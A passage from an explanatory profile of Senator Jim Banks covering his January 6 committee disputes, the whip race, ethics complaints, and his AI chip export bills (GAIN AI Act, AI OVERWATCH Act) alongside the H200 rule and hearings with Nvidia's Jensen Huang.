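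Pelosi had the power to do this under the resolution, but her decision gave Republicans a fair complaint that the minority had not picked its own representatives. McCarthy made the imbalance worse by withdrawing the three members she had accepted, when he could have kept them and named two others.

Banks continued to claim the role Pelosi had denied him. On 16 September he wrote to Deb Haaland, the interior secretary, asking for any information her department gave the committee, and signed the letter "Ranking Member". Cheney revealed the letter on 21 October, during a House debate on holding Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon in contempt for ignoring a subpoena. Banks was leading the opposition to the contempt resolution and had just told the House that Pelosi had kept him off the committee. The full letter is in the Congressional Record's *Recommending That the House Find Stephen K.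 Bannon in Contempt of Congress* (2021).

His office called the focus on the signature "a bizarre Democrat narrative" and said the letter made clear that he had been unable to serve. He did write in the letter that Pelosi "refused to allow me to fulfill my duties as Ranking Member", but that wording still implies that he held the post, and he was requesting information on that basis. In *Indiana congressman signed letter as top Republican on Jan. 6 committee*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Bill McCarthy (2021) rated the claim false and cited a report that similar letters went to the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments.

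In the Bannon debate, Banks argued that the committee was conducting a criminal investigation, that Congress had no authority to do so, and that the subpoenas served no legislative purpose. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat on the committee, replied that it needed evidence about who had planned and paid for the events of that day in order to recommend new laws. Banks also said the FBI had found that the attack "wasn't coordinated". That went further than the news report his side put into the record. Officials in that report described no central plot but had found that groups of Oath Keepers and Proud Boys aimed to break in. Juries later convicted leaders of both groups of seditious conspiracy.

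Banks wanted Congress to examine why the Capitol was so poorly defended, and he and the other four nominees looked into it themselves. They had no subpoena power, dedicated funding or permanent staff, so they relied on voluntary interviews, many of them with Capitol Police officers and officials, according to Axios' *GOP's shadow Jan. 6 committee targets Capitol Police "negligence"* (2022).

The five members published *Security Failures at the United States Capitol on January 6, 2021* in December 2022, a day before the select committee released its own report. They found that the police had enough intelligence to expect violence, but a reorganisation of the intelligence unit weeks earlier had left analysts unable to use it properly. Officers lacked training and equipment, and one said he had gone into the fight with only a police-issue baseball cap. The members recommended adding two people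 to the Capitol Police Board, which oversees the force, and making the board answer more regularly to Congress.

They also blamed Pelosi. Their evidence was that the House sergeant at arms, Paul Irving, worked closely with her staff and left Republicans out of security discussions. In one email he asked a senior Democratic aide to "act surprised" when he sent information to both parties. This evidence supports the complaint about favouritism, but not the claim that Pelosi was mainly responsible for the Capitol's defences. Irving was one of three voting members of the police board, and another was the sergeant at arms of the Senate, which Republicans then controlled.

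In CNN's *Republicans release their own US Capitol riot report focused on security failures*, Cohen, Grayer and colleagues described the security breakdowns as well documented but noted that the Republican report did not address other efforts to disrupt the transfer of power. The report therefore helps explain why the police lost control of the building, but not why the crowd was trying to get in. Banks still regards the select committee as illegitimate and, as a senator, has called for an investigation of all its members.

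### The whip race and the move to the Senate

Republicans narrowly won the House in November 2022, and Banks ran for majority whip, the leader who counts votes and persuades members to support the party's position. He led the first ballot with 82 votes to 72 for Tom Emmer of Minnesota and 71 for Drew Ferguson of Georgia (*Indiana's Banks loses bid to join U.S. House GOP leadership team*, Indianapolis Business Journal). After Ferguson was eliminated, Emmer gained 43 votes to Banks's 24 and won 115–106. Emmer had spent the previous four years running the party's House campaign committee, a job that involves helping colleagues win their seats.

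The idea of Banks running for the Senate predated his defeat. Townhall's *After Losing Bid for House Majority Whip, Here's What May Be Next* (2022) pointed out that a reporter had mentioned the possibility a month before the vote. But the loss left him without a leadership post to give up, and within days Indy Politics cited sources who said he was "all in" if Mike Braun ran for governor. Banks gave China as his reason, saying on The Clay Travis and Buck Sexton Show that the House was taking up that fight and the Senate was not doing enough.

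### Other positions and ethics complaints

Banks opposes abortion and welcomed the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to it. He also opposes same-sex marriage and voted that year against the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires federal and state governments to recognise such marriages. In 2023 he founded an Anti-Woke Caucus in the House and voted for a moratorium on aid to Ukraine. During his first House campaign he called climate change "largely leftist propaganda", and he later promoted RSC budgets that opposed carbon taxes and the Paris climate agreement.

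In February 2021, Banks and about a dozen other Republicans had colleagues vote for them under a pandemic rule, citing the public health emergency, while they attended a conservative conference in Florida. A watchdog group, Campaign for Accountability, asked the House Ethics Committee to investigate, but the committee announced no penalty. That October, Business Insider reported that Banks had failed to properly disclose sales of shares in Kroger, Roblox and Starbucks worth up to $45,000. Federal law requires members to report such trades within 45 days, and the usual fee for a late report is $200. The public record shows no further sanction against Banks.

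## In the Senate: committee seats and the effort to limit AI chip exports

Banks sits on four Senate committees: Armed Services; Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs; Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; and Veterans' Affairs. According to Legisletter, a service for writing to lawmakers, he also chairs the labor committee's subcommittee on employment and workplace safety.

Two of these seats matter most for Banks's work on AI, though he chairs neither committee. The Banking Committee oversees export controls, so bills on chip exports normally start there. Armed Services writes the Senate's version of the NDAA, which gives such bills another way to reach a vote.

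The chips are the processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest designer of advanced AI chips, relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Companies need a Commerce Department licence to export controlled chips to China. The department can tighten or loosen its terms without a vote in Congress, but Banks wants to put limits into law.

His main partner has been Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's ranking member and one of the Senate's most liberal Democrats. In June 2025 they wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about its reported plan for a research centre in Shanghai. They warned that the centre could expose chip designs to theft and help the Chinese military, according to *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

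### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Banks's first major chip bill was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before sending them to countries of concern, but it would not have banned the exports. The countries of concern were about two dozen states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

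The version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* that Banks introduced in November (U.S. Senate, 2025) covered data-centre chips above any of several technical limits. One was a "total processing performance" of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Another was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. Because of the bandwidth limit, the bill covered Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced processing power that the company had designed for China under earlier controls.

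A seller applying for a licence would have had to certify four things:

1. **First claim:** It had advertised the chips publicly and given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. Any American who asked for some or all of the chips would get preference, but had to take real steps towards completing the purchase within another 15 business days.
2. **No backlog:** It was not running late on American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that used similar production lines or supplies. Waits within normal delivery times did not count.
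3. **No foreseeable shortage:** It did not expect the export to cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, over the following 12 months.
4. **Equal terms:** It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or conditions.

Commerce would have had to reject any application without the certification. Nothing in the bill obliged it to approve an application that had one.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company ordered 10,000 H20s. Nvidia would advertise them, and if an American university asked for 2,000 and signed a contract in time, Nvidia would have to give it preference, leaving 8,000 for the Chinese company. But if Nvidia were months late in delivering newer chips to an American company, and Commerce considered those chips comparable, Nvidia could not certify that it had no backlog. The Chinese company would then get nothing, even if no other American buyer wanted an H20.

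The backlog test could therefore have been much stricter than the first claim, which drew most of the attention. The test's effect would have depended on how Commerce defined a comparable chip.

The bill would also have loosened some controls. "Trusted" American companies could have installed chips in their own facilities abroad without certain licences, as long as the facilities were not in a country of concern. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, undergo annual checks and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company.

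### From Senate passage to a separate bill

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on 9 October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026. The House version of the NDAA had no similar provision, so whether the measure became law depended on negotiations between the chambers.

Banks kept revising the GAIN AI Act and told Bloomberg Government that the changes had made it "stronger in a lot of ways" without altering its intent (*Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). On 6 November he introduced it as a separate bill, S.3150. His co-sponsors were Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Warren, Chris Coons and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

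The measure had broad support in the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense law in December after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, according to Lawfare. The separate bill went to the Banking Committee. Banks was still promoting it in March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported on his appearance at a technology forum in Washington.

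### The arguments over the bill

Much of the dispute was about whether American buyers were short of chips. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

Others doubted this. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quoted Huang telling investors that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later said the remark was about renting chips through the cloud. It also argued that selling H20s did not affect its supply of other products. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought that chips made for China left fewer for other customers, because TSMC could not make enough to meet demand.

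Allen's argument is more convincing than Nvidia's for future production, because different chips can compete for the same factory capacity. Nvidia's reply did not address this. Allen's argument is weaker for H20s Nvidia had already made, since blocking their sale would not have produced more chips for Americans.

The trade lawyer Thomas Howell took the opposite side in a commentary for Allen's own think tank, CSIS, titled *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He called the bill protectionism because it would have restricted older chips that he did not consider a security threat. He also expected the paperwork to slow deliveries to everyone, including Americans.

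The American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* raised a different problem, arguing that American start-ups and universities struggled to get chips mainly because of high prices and the buying power of a few large cloud companies. A first claim on chips would not lower the price for them. The group, which favours free markets, also warned that lost foreign sales would leave less money for research, and that the controls might extend to gaming consoles. Banks's November version addressed the concern about consoles by excluding chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

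The White House had a broader objection. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American technology. He argued that if they could not buy it, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would take their business and then compete for customers around the world.

Banks answered Nvidia mostly by questioning its motives. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, he called putting American buyers first "common sense" and said the company's expensive lobbying made him suspicious. He has a point, since a seller with no American buyers waiting could easily have met most of the conditions. But his answer did not address the cost of delays or the risk of helping Huawei.

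Banks said the bill "will not restrict chip exports to our allies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025). That is broadly true of the November text, which applied to countries of concern and companies based there. According to Transformer, an earlier version also covered countries that hosted, or planned to host, an adversary's military or intelligence base.

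### Did the H200 rule adopt his ideas?

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. The Commerce Department put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that they would deny it.

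Banks's office later wrote that the rule had incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. Its text partly supports this. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. These conditions closely resemble the bill's tests for backlogs and production capacity. The rule also caps total exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the computing power that American customers have received from the same chip, a limit the bill lacked.

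But the rule leaves out the bill's best-known feature, the requirement that sellers advertise the chips and give American buyers first claim to them. It also omits the bill's ban on offering better terms abroad and its exemption for trusted companies. Under the rule, an application without the certification faces a presumption of denial, whereas the bill required Commerce to deny it.

Banks proposed his conditions as an extra barrier to exports, while Commerce used similar ones to open a largely closed market. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which was close to Sacks's argument against Banks's bill. The claim by Banks's office is fair about protecting American supply, but it overstates the bill's role in the policy as a whole.

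### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's next bill dealt more directly with what China could buy. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, and Warren called the Senate version she was planning with Banks a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. Banks introduced it on 30 April as S.4456, again with three sponsors from each party.

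The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two tiers. The Commerce Department would have to deny every licence to export top-tier chips to a country of concern. This tier includes any data-centre chip with a processing score of 21,000 or more, which is also the cutoff in the H200 rule. It also includes many less powerful chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban simply by designing a new chip that scores just below 21,000. A new chip with low processing power and fast memory, like the H20, could still fall into the lower tier.

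The lower tier includes the H200. At least 30 days before approving a licence for one of these chips, Commerce would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The wait would double to 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes Congress's summer break. Commerce would have to certify that:

- the buyer would not support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
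- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans;
- it would not weaken the US lead in total computing power;
- it would not harm national security.

The committees would see the evidence, but the bill gives them no veto. To stop a sale, Congress would have to pass a law or pressure the administration.

The bill would also cancel all existing licences for these chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after Commerce sends Congress a national strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could last as long as Commerce takes to write it. Trusted American companies would again get easier rules for facilities outside countries under arms embargoes.

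FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, endorsed the bill on the day Banks introduced it. Banks presented the bill as support for Trump's policy, and his office said it would turn the president's ban on exporting the most capable chips into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). That description fits the most capable chips, but for the H200 the bill would have done nearly the opposite by cancelling licences that Trump had chosen to allow.

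The version that Banks got into the Senate's NDAA for 2027 in July seems closer to the administration's position. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, where the April bill had no end date. Before approving licences for less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

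- undermine American supply or divert factory capacity;
- break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what;
- help unauthorised users reach them remotely.

These conditions are largely the same as the H200 rule's. That rule relies mainly on certification by exporters, but Commerce would now have to assure Congress that the conditions are met. The office's summary still includes the national strategy and a ban on blanket licences. It omits the cancellation of existing licences and the exemption for trusted companies, so the new version may have dropped those two provisions.

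| | GAIN AI Act (S.3150) | H200 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (S.4456) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | Possible, after Americans have first claim | Possible, after case-by-case review | Frozen until the strategy is ready, then possible with notice to Congress |
| More powerful chips | Same conditions as the H200 | Presumption of denial | Banned |
| Protection for US buyers | First claim and backlog test | No delays to US orders; exports capped at half of US shipments | Commerce certifies that supply will not suffer |
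| Role of Congress | None in individual licences | None in individual licences | 30 or 60 days' notice, no veto |

The last confirmed step was in July, when the Senate included the measure in its NDAA. Negotiators could still remove it before the bill becomes law, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In late November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing Republican support for tighter limits.

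### The disputes with Lutnick and Huang

By then, smuggling had become as large an issue as legal sales. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro, a computer maker that buys Nvidia chips, with smuggling. The case involved about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware (*US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). Banks and Warren then asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and for intermediaries.

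They also asked him to investigate Huang. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported their concern that Huang's assurances about smuggling might have influenced the decision to grant Nvidia licences.

By November Banks was criticising Lutnick himself. He told Fox News on 12 November that Commerce, "it appears, used loopholes" to allow some chip sales even though Trump had directed it not to. He wanted Lutnick to testify to the Banking Committee as soon as possible. Raw Story's *‘Remarkable’: MAGA senator turns on Trump Cabinet official over growing scandal* (2026) quoted a Punchbowl News reporter who found the criticism remarkable from a loyal ally of the administration.

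Banks blamed Lutnick but not Trump, who had personally approved sales of the H200. The accusation can therefore apply only to sales Trump had not approved, and Banks did not identify any in the remarks Raw Story quoted. A White House spokesman later said the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies. *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026) reports that Lutnick agreed to testify on 17 December and that the committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear.

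Huang testified first, on 3 December. The hearing covered smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Warren said the main questions were about national security, not Huang's private life (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

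Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings. That evening he told PBS News that Huang had known chips were reaching China (*Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). He also told CNN that he saw "inconsistencies" in the testimony and a "good chance" that Huang had lied (Parks, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*, 2026).

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) summarises the defence Huang gave in his opening statement and in answers to other senators. He told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He said Nvidia had obeyed export controls and, he believed, had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also said that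 Nvidia had developed software to help locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept it.

Huang still wanted to sell older generations of chips to China if the government allowed it. Banks was therefore right that Huang favoured more sales, but wanting to sell legally is different from tolerating smuggling. The admission about smuggling also supports the senators' doubts in March about Huang's earlier assurances. To prove that Huang lied, however, Banks would need to show that Huang knew those assurances were wrong when he gave them, and the admission does not establish that.

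A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Congress is still investigating, and several senators want to question Nvidia's board.

### AI beyond chips

When promoting his chip bills, Banks has described AI mainly as a military contest. He said in May 2026 that the United States was in an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party, and that the winner would "determine the future of global military superiority". He argues for keeping the technology from China's armed forces, but this argument does not cover what limits the American military should accept on its own use of AI, a question the 2020 task force he co-chaired had left largely to lawmakers.

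His 2026 releases on the AI OVERWATCH Act address export policy. They do not discuss AI's effect on jobs or the danger of people losing control of advanced systems, so they are a poor guide to his views on either subject. "Working Families First" called for more apprenticeships and technical training, and he could use his subcommittee on employment to examine how AI is changing work.

In July 2025, Banks joined a 99–1 Senate vote to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from 50 different sets of rules, while opponents objected to blocking state protections when Congress had not passed any of its own. Because nearly every senator voted the same way, the vote is weak evidence of which AI rules Banks would support.
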